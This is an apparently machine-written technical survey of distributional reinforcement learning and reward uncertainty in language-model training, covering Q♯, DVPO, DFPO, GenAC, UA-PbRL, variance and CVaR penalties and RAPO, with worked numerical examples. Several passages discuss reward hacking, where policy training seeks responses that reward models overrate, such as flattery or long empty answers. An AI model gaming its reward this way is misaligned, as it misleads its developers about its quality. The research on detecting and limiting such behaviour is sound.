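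The policy may not receive z as an input, even if the model that predicts returns does. Suppose half the users give answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and the other half do the reverse. A policy that receives the user's group as an input earns 1, but without that input it earns an average of 0.5 with either answer. An operator that picks the best action separately for each z would assign a value of 1 in both cases. If the policy does not receive z, the operator should pick the action with the highest return averaged over z.

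Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, study this problem formally (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards). Each episode uses one of several reward functions, drawn at the start and hidden from the agent, as when different users visit a website. The best policy has to use past rewards, because they give clues about which function was drawn. Knowing only the average reward for each action is not enough to find this policy.

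For two equally likely reward functions and rewards of 0 or 1, the missing information is in the covariances, which measure how rewards at two steps vary together. Let δ be half the difference between the two groups' chances of rewarding a step. The covariance between steps i and j is then δ_i · δ_j. Suppose one group rewards three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Every average is 0.5, but the covariances are 0.12 for steps 1 and 2, 0.08 for steps 1 and 3, and 0.06 for steps 2 and 3. From these,

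δ₁² = 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06 = 0.16

so δ₁ is 0.4, and step 1 has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The same calculation works for the other steps.

This requires episodes in which one person judges several steps. If each step goes to a different rater, the covariances are zero, however many labels the dataset contains. Some steps also never occur in the same episode, but the algorithm of Kwon and colleagues works despite these gaps. The number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, and they prove that no method can avoid this in general. The algorithm therefore can't be applied directly to language models, which have far too many states. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) considers more than two reward functions, in proportions unknown to the learner.

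### A separate Bellman equation for model uncertainty

Limited data creates a similar problem, because anything it leaves uncertain at one step usually remains uncertain at the next. Dabney and colleagues stress that a return distribution is not meant to capture this uncertainty.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a second Bellman equation for that doubt. They start from a posterior distribution, which says how plausible each possible set of transition probabilities P is given the data. Each possible P implies one expected return, V(s), so uncertainty about P makes V(s) uncertain too. They call the distribution of V(s) the value distribution. (Bellemare and colleagues use the same term for the return distribution.) For a given policy, the equation is

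V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · V(s′)

where r(s) is the expected reward and P(s′ | s) is the unknown probability of moving to s′. The sum averages over next states. The distributional Bellman operator instead keeps the outcomes apart, which is why it preserves their randomness.

The running example shows the difference. Suppose the next return is 4 from a good state and 0 from a bad one, and let X be the probability of reaching the good state. If X is known to be ½, then V(s) is 1 with no variance, although the return has a variance of 2. If the data instead leave ¼ and ¾ as equally plausible values for X, then V(s) = 0.5 × 4X is either 0.5 or 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. The return is still −1, 1 or 3 with the same probabilities as before, so its variance is still 2, but 0.25 of that now comes from model uncertainty and 1.75 from random outcomes.

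Luis and colleagues prove that their operator is a γ-contraction in the Wasserstein distance under three strong assumptions: what can be inferred from the data about one state and action is independent of what can be inferred about any other, episodes end, and no state occurs twice in an episode. Text generation meets the last condition because every new token makes the text longer. In a small test problem that broke the assumptions, the error in the predicted distribution grew with the covariance between the transition probability and the next value. In a grid world, where an agent can return to the same square, the predictions were still good, and the distribution narrowed around the true value as data accumulated.

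For a language model, adding a token to the text has a known result, so the main uncertainty is about the reward model rather than the transitions. Luis and colleagues note that their theory extends to unknown rewards. But the independence assumption would be hard to defend, because one neural network scores every step. For example, a reward model that overrates flattery will probably do so throughout a conversation.

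Suppose half the reward models in an ensemble score each of ten steps 1 point too high and the other half score them 1 point too low. Drawing a new model at every step gives a variance of 10 for the undiscounted total. Keeping one model for the whole conversation gives 100, which correctly reflects the uncertainty about which half is right. Luis and colleagues likewise use one member of their ensemble of transition models for each simulated sequence instead of switching between steps.

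An ensemble can also track both kinds of uncertainty by having each member predict a full return distribution. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combine members that use C51's projection with members that use quantiles. The two types of member generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs, so a large distance between their predictions suggests the model lacks data there. When the members learn from a shared target, this distance reflects only the error in one backup. Zanger and colleagues therefore use another Bellman-style recursion to add up the errors over later steps. For example, an error of 0.1 at every step can add up to 1 when γ is 0.9.

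Some of the disagreement comes from the projections. In the running example, projecting the same, fully known return onto C51's grid and onto the three quantiles gives distributions that are exactly 1 apart in 1-Wasserstein distance. More data would not reduce that gap, but a finer grid and more quantiles would.

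## Return distributions in preference-based and language-model training

The distributional Bellman operator becomes much simpler when a language model writes a single response. Choosing a token a determines the next state s′, which is the old text s with a added, and the reward usually comes once, after the last token. Without discounting, the return distribution of an unfinished text is therefore a weighted average of the distributions one token later:

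P(Z(s, a) = z) = Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) · P(Z(s′, a′) = z)

At the last token, Z is the reward of the finished response, so repeated backups pass the final rewards to earlier tokens through every continuation the policy might generate. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose either of two next tokens. After one, 90% of completions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0; after the other, 50% earn 1. So before the choice, 70% of completions earn 1.

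This backup never adds two rewards together, so the rewards at different steps don't have to be independent. The values also stay on C51's grid of fixed scores if the final rewards lie on it, so the projection adds no variance. Neither advantage holds in a conversation where every turn earns a reward, and the user's replies make the next state random again.

The backup merges spread from variation in the policy's outputs with spread from disagreement among raters. A return of 1 or 5 with equal probability could mean that the policy might write a good ending or a bad one, or that raters disagree about every ending. Further training can remove only the spread that comes from the policy.

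### Q♯ and the value of the next token

Developers can also sample from the return distribution without a Bellman backup, by letting a policy finish a text and recording the reward. Each recorded reward is one sample. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such samples to steer a language model without changing its weights.

Their target is the optimal policy for KL-penalised training, which multiplies the reference probability of each complete response by exp(R/β), where R is its reward. Adding up all the responses that begin with the same token gives that token's probability:

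π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · E[exp(R / β)]

The average runs over the completions that the reference policy would write after a. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β expresses it in units of reward:

Q(s, a) = β log E[exp(R / β)]

If 70% of completions score 1, the rest score 0 and β is 0.5, the value is 0.5 × log(0.7 × e² + 0.3), or about 0.85. The mean is only 0.70. The value is higher because the optimal policy will also favour successful completions at later tokens, so it will succeed more often than the reference policy. It rises to 0.96 at β = 0.1, where the policy can depart further from the reference, and falls to 0.72 at β = 5. (If the spread came from doubt about the reward itself, the same formula would reward a gamble, since no choice of later tokens could secure the 1.)

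Earlier methods, including controlled decoding (CD), steer generation using the mean return. Zhou and colleagues use a choice between two branches to show that this can fall far short of the optimal policy. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for a mean of 0.05. As β approaches zero, CD always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy goes right and takes the path that earns 1.

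Q♯ learns the reward distribution in rounds. The current steered policy begins a response, the reference policy takes over at a random point and finishes it, and the algorithm records the reward. Every token after the switch becomes a training example, and the model fits the recorded rewards by maximum likelihood. The new estimates define the steered policy for the next round. The steered policy writes the openings because the estimates have to be accurate on the texts it produces. The fitted distribution doesn't depend on β, so developers can change β later without retraining.

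Zhou and colleagues prove that the steered policy approaches the optimal one if the model can represent the true reward distributions. Over K rounds of a slightly modified algorithm, the total shortfall grows at most in proportion to √K, or to log K if the rewards after each token vary little. But the constants are large. The bound grows with the number of possible tokens and, for rewards between 0 and 1, contains a factor that can reach exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the value in the main experiments.

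The experiments used school and competition mathematics problems. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model estimated the values and steered 8-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reference model and benchmark | Unsteered | CD | Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
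| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ scored only 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than CD, and the MATH test had only 500 problems. But its KL divergence was less than half of CD's in every case, which fits the theory well. The small value model also raised the MATH accuracy of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 60.6% to 63.1%.

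These tests provide little evidence about learning a whole distribution. An answer is right or wrong, so the reward distribution after each token is a single probability p, which is all the formula needs. On the validation sets, replacing the likelihood loss with squared error lowered scores by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, but that ablation compares two ways of learning one number. Graded rewards would be a better test because tokens with the same mean reward can then have different values. With β = 0.5, a token whose completions all score 0.5 has a value of 0.5, while one whose completions score 0 or 1 equally often has a value of 0.72. A model that predicts only the mean would predict 0.5 for both.

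### Quantile critics in DVPO and DFPO

Q♯ leaves the language model's weights alone. PPO changes them, with the help of a critic, a model that estimates the expected reward from each token onwards. If V_t is the estimate at token t, the method known as generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes

A_t = (r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t) + γλA_{t+1}

The term in brackets is the change in expected return at one step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. Training makes a token more likely when its advantage A_t is positive. Suppose a response has two tokens, the critic's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the first, the final reward is 1, γ is 1 and λ is 0.5. The first token's advantage is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

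*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each of the critic's value estimates with 200 quantiles, averaged over three prediction heads. It applies the GAE formula to each quantile position separately, then averages the 200 results into one advantage for the policy. Because the formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, this average equals the advantage from a scalar critic whose estimate is the mean of the quantiles. The distribution can therefore affect the policy only by changing the mean that the critic learns.

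The critic's loss deliberately changes that mean. Alongside quantile regression, it gives extra weight to errors in the low quantiles, matches the averages of the lowest and highest 10% to their targets, and penalises a mean below the target but not one above it. It also penalises variance that is too high in the lower tail or too low in the upper tail. If the target variance is 1, a prediction of 2 is penalised only in the lower tail, and a prediction of 0.5 only in the upper tail. Zhu and colleagues want to suppress misleading low rewards while keeping the signal from high ones. As a result, the critic is no longer trained to describe the return distribution accurately.

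Two months later, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed list of quantiles with a flow, a process related to the one used in the diffusion reward model. The critic draws 50 random starting values and a network moves each one towards a possible return. During training, the network learns velocities along straight lines from starting values to target returns. For a starting value of −1 and a target return of 1, the velocity is 2. Sorting the endpoints gives the quantiles. Further losses shape the tails, as in DVPO, and keep the paths smooth.

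In their discussion of DFPO, Zhu and colleagues favour covering the whole path in a single step, which they say filters out noise. Under the basic flow loss, a single step would also remove the spread of the return distribution. The starting value contains no information about the target, so the best initial velocity points at the mean return. For example, if the return is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, starting values of −1, 0 and 1 get velocities of 1.7, 0.7 and −0.3, and all three end at 0.7. Any spread that remains after a single step must come from the additional losses or from imperfect training.

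### Subtracting matching quantiles

DVPO and DFPO both compute a distribution of advantages by subtracting quantiles of the same rank, starting with the lowest from the lowest. Suppose the returns at two neighbouring tokens are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. This method gives a difference of 0, which is correct if the two returns are always equal. If they are independent, the difference is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If they always differ, it is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The critic predicts each return separately, so its output does not indicate which case applies.

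The mean difference is 0 in all three cases, so DVPO's averaged advantages are unaffected. The problem would affect a policy that used the spread or a low quantile of the advantage. Zhu and colleagues say that DFPO's calculation propagates the full distributional shape for risk-sensitive optimisation, but the matching determines much of that shape.

The critic also learns from these vectors, because its target is its old estimate plus the advantage. At λ = 0, the old estimate cancels and leaves the ordinary backup from the next token. At λ = 1 without discounting, only the observed final reward remains. Intermediate values of λ average the two position by position, which can produce rewards that no response earns. For example, if the next token's quantiles are 0 and 1, the final reward is 1 and λ is 0.5, the target quantiles are 0.5 and 1, even when every response earns either 0 or 1. QRM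 has the same flaw because it averages attribute quantiles.

### Results under noisy rewards

Both studies trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model from 2025, on science or mathematics questions. The researchers labelled each question with the model's own most common answer in five attempts rather than the correct one, so some labels were wrong. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, three in science and four in mathematics. The figures for the untrained model and the three existing methods come from the DVPO study. GRPO and Reinforce++ need no critic.

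| Method | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 35.3 |
| PPO | 37.3 | 34.7 |
| Reinforce++ | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| DVPO | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| DFPO | 40.3 | 39.3 |

DVPO and DFPO lead in both columns, but the margins are uncertain. More than half of DVPO's five-point lead over PPO after mathematics training comes from AIME24, a contest with only 30 problems. The DFPO study reports 38.1 for Reinforce++ after mathematics training, 1.5 points higher than the DVPO study, although the untrained model scores the same in both. That discrepancy is larger than any difference between DVPO and DFPO.

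In the ablation, a critic trained with quantile regression alone scored 36.6 after science training, lower than PPO with its scalar critic. Zhu and colleagues reached 39.6 by adding the other losses one at a time. The largest single gain, 1.4 points, came from training the three heads to agree, which developers could also do with three scalar critics. In the DFPO ablation, adding the flow to the plain quantile critic raised the score from 36.6 to 38.3. The more flexible critic may have helped, but no run tested a scalar critic as large as the flow critic.

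In a third task, the policy handled customer calls and learned from a reward model with known errors. DVPO scored 86.8, PPO 85.2 and GRPO 28.8. The policy had scored 86.3 before this training, so DVPO mostly avoided the damage that noisy rewards did to the others. This makes stability the better-supported benefit here. Longer training widened the gap in the DFPO study, where PPO had fallen to 61.6 after 1,000 steps and DFPO stood at 87.3.

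It is less clear how a return distribution would filter out wrong labels. A wrong label is the same each time the question is used, so every correct answer earns 0 and every answer that matches the label earns 1. The critic therefore trains on rewards that are consistent but reversed. It can treat the error as noise only to the extent that it generalises from similar questions with correct labels.

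### A critic that reasons

A critic can also improve by reasoning for longer before it outputs a single number. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) introduced GenAC, in which the critic reads an unfinished solution, reasons in writing about the solution's progress and errors, and then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing this rating by 10 gives the value estimate v.

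The argument for this design comes from complexity theory. A transformer that answers in one pass can perform only a limited number of sequential computations, and some value functions probably require more. Written reasoning supplies the extra steps. The theory concerns worst cases, so Shan and colleagues also tested the argument by training scalar and reasoning critics to predict how often a fixed policy would solve a problem. The scalar critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Their error barely fell as the models grew and varied widely between runs. The reasoning critics had lower error at every size, and their error fell as the models grew.

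The critic needs knowledge of the policy as much as skill at mathematics. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, and it is first trained to imitate GPT-5's reasoning. With the same prompt, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, while the 8B critic reached 0.051 after reinforcement learning. The critic's reward for an estimate v and an outcome r of 0 or 1 was 1 − (r − v)². The same squared-error rule would also train a judge to report its actual estimates of vote shares.

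The better estimates modestly improved policy training. GenAC averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained scalar critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Shan and colleagues report that GenAC also outperformed the other methods in repeated runs. Each GenAC iteration needed about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration.

When the reward is 0 or 1, GenAC can represent the whole return distribution with one number, the success probability. An estimate of 0.7 could also be put into Q♯'s formula, giving 0.85. With such rewards, DVPO's 200 quantiles add no information beyond an accurate probability, and GenAC makes that probability more accurate. Nobody has yet compared a reasoning critic with a quantile critic on the same task, and the two lines of work used different labels, so their scores don't show which is better.

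### A learned reward distribution inside the backup

In Q♯, DVPO, DFPO and GenAC, each finished response has one fixed reward, and only the future is random. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, also make the reward random and feed it into a distributional backup. Their method, UA-PbRL, mainly controls simulated robots. It is offline, meaning it learns only from a fixed set of recorded paths and comparisons between them.

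The method defines a path's reward as its log-odds of beating an average path, and it describes the uncertainty about each path's win probability with a Beta distribution. In the simplest version, the distribution starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, and each comparison adds a real win or loss. A path with 3 wins in 4 comparisons gets an estimated win probability of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18. With 300 wins in 400, the estimate is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.02. The spread shrinks as data accumulate, so it represents model uncertainty.

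*Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, attributed the uncertainty to raters' diverse backgrounds. The 2025 explanation, too few comparisons, fits the method better and is also consistent with a grid-world experiment. When the researchers raised the share of votes for risky paths from 60% to 80%, the predicted mean rewards moved apart, but the difference in their spread hardly changed.

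An iterative update then combines the Beta distribution with the Bradley-Terry likelihood to find the most plausible reward for each path. The Beta distribution already includes the comparisons, so the update counts them twice. If the first path's four opponents were all average, the Beta distribution contributes 4 wins and 2 losses and the likelihood adds 3 wins and 1 loss, so the path's odds of winning become 7 to 3.

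Finally, a transformer learns a Gaussian reward for each step. It draws a reward for every step of a path, adds them up, applies the update to the total and trains on the squared distance between the old and new totals. This loss shares a weakness with URM's squared-error version. Xu and colleagues prove that the update leads to the same total from any starting point, so a fully trained model would draw that total every time and have no spread. They rely on stopping after a fixed number of updates, when the totals still differ. The resulting spread was still informative. In the first grid world, the standard deviation was about 0.08 per step in the risky area and 0.002 elsewhere.

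The critic predicts quantiles of the return. Its target for each step is a reward drawn from the learned Gaussian plus a discounted quantile from the next step, and a further penalty lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. This method fully combines a learned reward distribution with a distributional backup, but it treats the reward's uncertainty as independent across steps. Errors from scarce comparisons probably persist from one step to the next, so the critic is likely to understate the risk.

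The policy maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the worst 10% of returns. It tracks the rewards collected so far, since it must collect more in the remaining steps when a run has gone badly. The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot that could take a short route through an area with random disturbances.

| Method | Mean reward | Worst 10% | Steps in risky area |
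| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward, ordinary critic | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Scalar reward, distributional critic | −1,583 | −2,922 | 69 |
| Ensemble of rewards, risk-averse policy | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 |
| UA-PbRL, maximising the mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| UA-PbRL, uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

UA-PbRL had a somewhat lower average reward but much better worst cases. Removing either the learned prior or the risk-averse objective made the results worse. But the dataset favoured this approach, because random disturbances made the risky paths more varied. Each risky path therefore appeared in fewer comparisons, so a policy that avoided unfamiliar paths also avoided danger. On each of four tasks with real human preferences, UA-PbRL again had the best worst-case reward. Xu and colleagues attribute this result, too, to the rarity of risky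 behaviour in the data. Where rare behaviour is unusually good, the same caution would steer the policy away from it.

UA-PbRL was also tested on language models, using a critic with 128 quantiles and a dataset of 10,000 safety comparisons constructed so that safe responses outnumbered harmful ones. GPT-4o compared the trained models with their starting points on 280 prompts. UA-PbRL won 61.1% of comparisons with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 65.7% with Llama-3-8B, against 53.2% and 59.3% for ordinary RLHF. Distributional preference learning with a risk-averse objective won 60.7% and 62.9%. UA-PbRL's lead over it is one prompt with the smaller model and eight with the larger one, too few to show that carrying the reward distribution through the backup caused the improvement.

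## Turning a reward distribution into a training signal

UA-PbRL trained its policy on the average of the worst returns, which is one way to reduce a distribution to a single number. That number, the effective reward, replaces r(x, y) in the KL-penalised objective. The common rules other than the mean give a lower score to a response whose reward varies a lot. This can prevent reward hacking if the variation comes from gaps in the reward model's training, but if it comes from disagreement between people, the rule determines whose preferences count.

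### Rules for an effective reward

Suppose ten reward models score one response. Eight give it 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the variance is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.8.

| Rule | Effective reward |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.6 |
| Lower quantile, at level 0.1 | −1 |
| Average of the worst 40% (CVaR) | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × standard deviation | 0.2 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.28 |
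| Minimum over the ensemble | −1 |

A quantile can change abruptly with its level. The 0.25-quantile of these scores is 1 and does not reflect the two low scores, whereas CVaR averages all scores below its cut-off. The minimum depends on a single ensemble member, so one faulty model can give a good response a low score. For a Gaussian, a lower quantile is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations (1.28 for the 0.1-quantile).

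### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

Researchers usually estimate model uncertainty by training several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and measuring how much their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten such models, which score responses on a scale from 1 to 20, for *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a later revision of a 2024 paper. For the better response in each RewardBench pair, the median variance was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the category, or a standard deviation of about 2.

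Part of this spread has no effect on rankings. A model that scores everything two points higher than the others adds to the variance but ranks responses the same way. On reasoning problems, the average variance was 4.71 for the better response's score and only 0.09 for the difference between the two responses' scores. Such an offset adds about the same amount to every variance, so it mostly cancels out of a variance penalty when comparing responses, but not out of a standard deviation penalty. Two responses with variances of 0.1 and 1.1 have standard deviations 0.73 apart, but if an offset adds 4.6 to both variances, the standard deviations are only 0.22 apart. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before computing the penalty would avoid this.

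Small ensembles also give rough estimates of variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the relative error at about 71% for five members. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensemble members can share the same faults. If all ten models overrate long answers, their scores for a long, empty answer will agree, and no rule in the table will correct them.

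A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It keeps the backbone fixed and replaces the final weight vector w with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights, with mean m and covariance matrix S. The reward w · ψ(x, y) is then Gaussian too, with

mean = m · ψ and variance = ψᵀSψ

The reward variance is small for combinations of features that are common in the training data and large for rare ones. If the weights on two features have variances of 0.01 and 1, a response with features (1, 0) has a reward variance of 0.01 and one with features (0, 1) has a reward variance of 1. The method takes the features as given, so if the backbone gives a strange response the same features as an ordinary one, the variance will be low.

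### The cautious exponential reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious effective reward by imagining an adversary. The adversary may replace the believed reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays for the change:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Rewriting p in terms of Q* turns the expression in braces into

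β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the adversary chooses Q* and the effective reward is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

With the ten scores above and β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 65%, which lowers the average reward from 0.6 to −0.298. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.474 for changing the weights gives an effective reward of 0.18. With β = 0.1, the same change carries a smaller penalty, so the adversary moves nearly all the weight to the low scores and the effective reward falls to −0.84.

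As β grows without limit, the adversary can afford no change and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithm of E[exp(−r/β)] is −μ/β + σ²/(2β²), so the effective reward is exactly

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

Hahami and colleagues treat three rules that developers had used as separate heuristics as cases of one formula. The mean and the minimum are its two limits, and the variance penalty, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, is its Gaussian version.

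An optimistic counterpart comes from a different starting point. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal", after shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero, and averages this probability over the uncertainty. The result is

r̃ = β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

which is 0.81 in the example. For a Gaussian it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty now raises the score. The difference between the rules is easy to see in the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(r̃/β). Each of the ten models would suggest its own multiplier, exp(r/β). The optimistic formula uses the arithmetic mean of these multipliers, the mean reward uses their geometric mean, and the cautious formula uses their harmonic mean. At β = 1 they are 2.25, 1.82 and 1.19.

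Q♯ also uses the optimistic formula to value a token. Optimism makes sense there because the policy can choose how to finish the text, but it has no control over which of ten reward models is right.

Neither formula follows from averaging the RLHF objective over the possible rewards, because that objective is linear in the reward and its average depends only on the mean reward. If p correctly described what the data imply about the true reward, maximising the mean would give the best expected result, and only developers who dislike risk would benefit from caution. The stronger argument for caution is that an ensemble doesn't give the correct p. Policy training searches for responses that the reward model overrates, and these tend to lie where the model had little data and its average score is least trustworthy.

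### Where the Gaussian form breaks down

The ten scores are far from Gaussian, so the Gaussian form is only an approximation to the exact formula:

| β | Exact cautious reward | Gaussian form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |
| 0.02 | −0.97 | −15.4 |

At β = 1, the Gaussian form is not cautious enough, since it ignores the fact that the unusual scores are all low. At β = 0.1, it is lower than the score of any of the ten models, and this happens whenever β is below 0.2. The exact formula can never leave the range between the minimum and the mean. (The table divides the squared distances by 10. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of models, which gives 0.24 and −2.96 in the first two rows.)

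They still recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, because ten or fewer scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. This is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread. But Fang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of β = 0.02 in their PPO runs, and with a coefficient that small, a few models whose scores differ from the rest could dominate training.

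The recommendation also assumes that the adversary's penalty coefficient equals the KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues make this choice for simplicity and note that the two have distinct roles. With β = 0.1, it implies a variance weight of 5, far larger than the 0.1 that Banerjee and colleagues used in their experiments. They describe 0.1 as the best setting found by Coste and colleagues, who introduced the variance penalty for ensembles. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so their proposed default remains untested.

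### Why a variance penalty depends on the scale

Doubling every reward doubles the mean and the standard deviation but multiplies the variance by four. A variance penalty can therefore reverse a ranking when nothing but the unit has changed. Here both penalties have a weight of 0.5:

| Response | Mean | Variance | With variance penalty | With deviation penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
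| H | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.25 |
| G, scores doubled | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| H, scores doubled | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the variance penalty, G scores higher than H on the original reward scale, but H scores higher when the rewards are doubled. G scores higher on both scales with the deviation penalty. Rankings by quantile, CVaR or minimum also stay the same when the rewards are doubled, but rankings by the exponential formula do so only if β doubles too.

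This matters most for Gaussian models that learn from comparisons alone, since their scale is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. A variance weight that works for one of these models has no clear meaning for another. A deviation penalty ranks the responses to a given prompt consistently, but the size of the gaps between their scores still affects how far the policy moves under a fixed KL penalty.

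### Using variance to limit the policy's movement

Variance can also control how far each response's probability may move, leaving the reward as it is. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did this by making the variance the KL coefficient. Their version of PPO maximises

R(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

so a change in probability costs more where the reward is uncertain. They trained 80 policies with this objective and 80 with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings. In one, GPT-2 learned from ten reward models based on Gemma-2B. In the other six, Mistral-7B or a small Qwen model learned from a commercial or open language model that gave each text a range of scores.

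The average reward was statistically the same for both methods in every setting, but the new objective reduced the variance between runs by a factor of 2.5 to 9. The share of runs that ended below the reference policy fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2, and from 36% to 7% for Mistral with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In three other settings, it fell by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The study reports p-values below 0.05 for these three as well, but the same test with 80 runs per method gives about 0.19 for one and 0.24 for the other two.

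A stronger KL penalty might explain much of the effect. As written, the algorithm replaces a coefficient of 1 with σ², which can be far above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100. Policies that stay closer to the reference would differ less from one another. When the researchers narrowed the scale to 1 to 10, the reduction in variance between runs shrank from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to smaller differences between the values of σ², but a smaller average penalty would have the same effect. Ordinary PPO with a larger constant coefficient would be the natural control.

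The same three researchers make a fairer comparison in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, where every method may move the same distance from the reference. They define risk as the probability that the new policy's true average reward is no higher than the reference policy's. Each score is assumed to equal the true reward plus Gaussian noise. For a small update, the true gain then has the same sign as a weighted sum of the noisy scores, and the risk is lowest when this sum has the highest ratio of mean to standard deviation. If the noise is independent between responses, the best update changes the probability of each response in proportion to

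(R(x, y) − c) / σ²(x, y)

where c is the average score for the prompt, weighted by 1/σ². With correlated noise, the full covariance matrix takes the place of the separate variances.

For example, suppose three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 1 and variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. The weighted average c is 1.55, and the three results are 0.36, 1.82 and −2.18. The second response gains the most, although the first has the highest score. If the first response had scored 0, its result would have been −0.36, a small reduction. Uncertainty therefore shrinks both positive and negative results, while a variance penalty always lowers an uncertain response's score.

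In simulations with known rewards and 50 to 1,000 possible responses, the policy ended below the reference 16% to 19% of the time with the ordinary update and 5% to 7% with the covariance method. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance made little difference, but subtracting the full variance raised the risk to between 20% and 33%.

The exact method is impractical for whole texts because their probabilities are extremely small. Banerjee and colleagues therefore use the ratio above as the reward in PPO, with its usual KL limit, and call the result Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO). They tested it on sets of 16 candidate responses to 512 prompts, where they could calculate the best update. When the reference policy strongly favoured some candidates, RAPO kept about half of the exact method's benefit, with a risk of 27.3%, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary reward and 23.4% for the exact method.

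The main experiment trained two language models with PPO, using an ensemble of 20 small reward models. A separate reward model from the AlpacaFarm project stood in for the true reward. The table gives the probability of ending with a lower reward than the reference policy under three KL limits.

| Training reward | Pythia-1.4B: 0.5 | 2 | 8 | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
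| Ensemble score | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

With the ordinary reward, the risk grows as the policy moves further away, as is usual in reward hacking. RAPO greatly reduces this growth for Pythia and eliminates it for Qwen, where the differences are too large to dismiss. But these figures count only failures, so they don't show how much the successful policies improved. The variance penalty was also tested at only one weight. Because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, its poor result is weak evidence against variance penalties in general.

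### Pessimistic scores in training and selection

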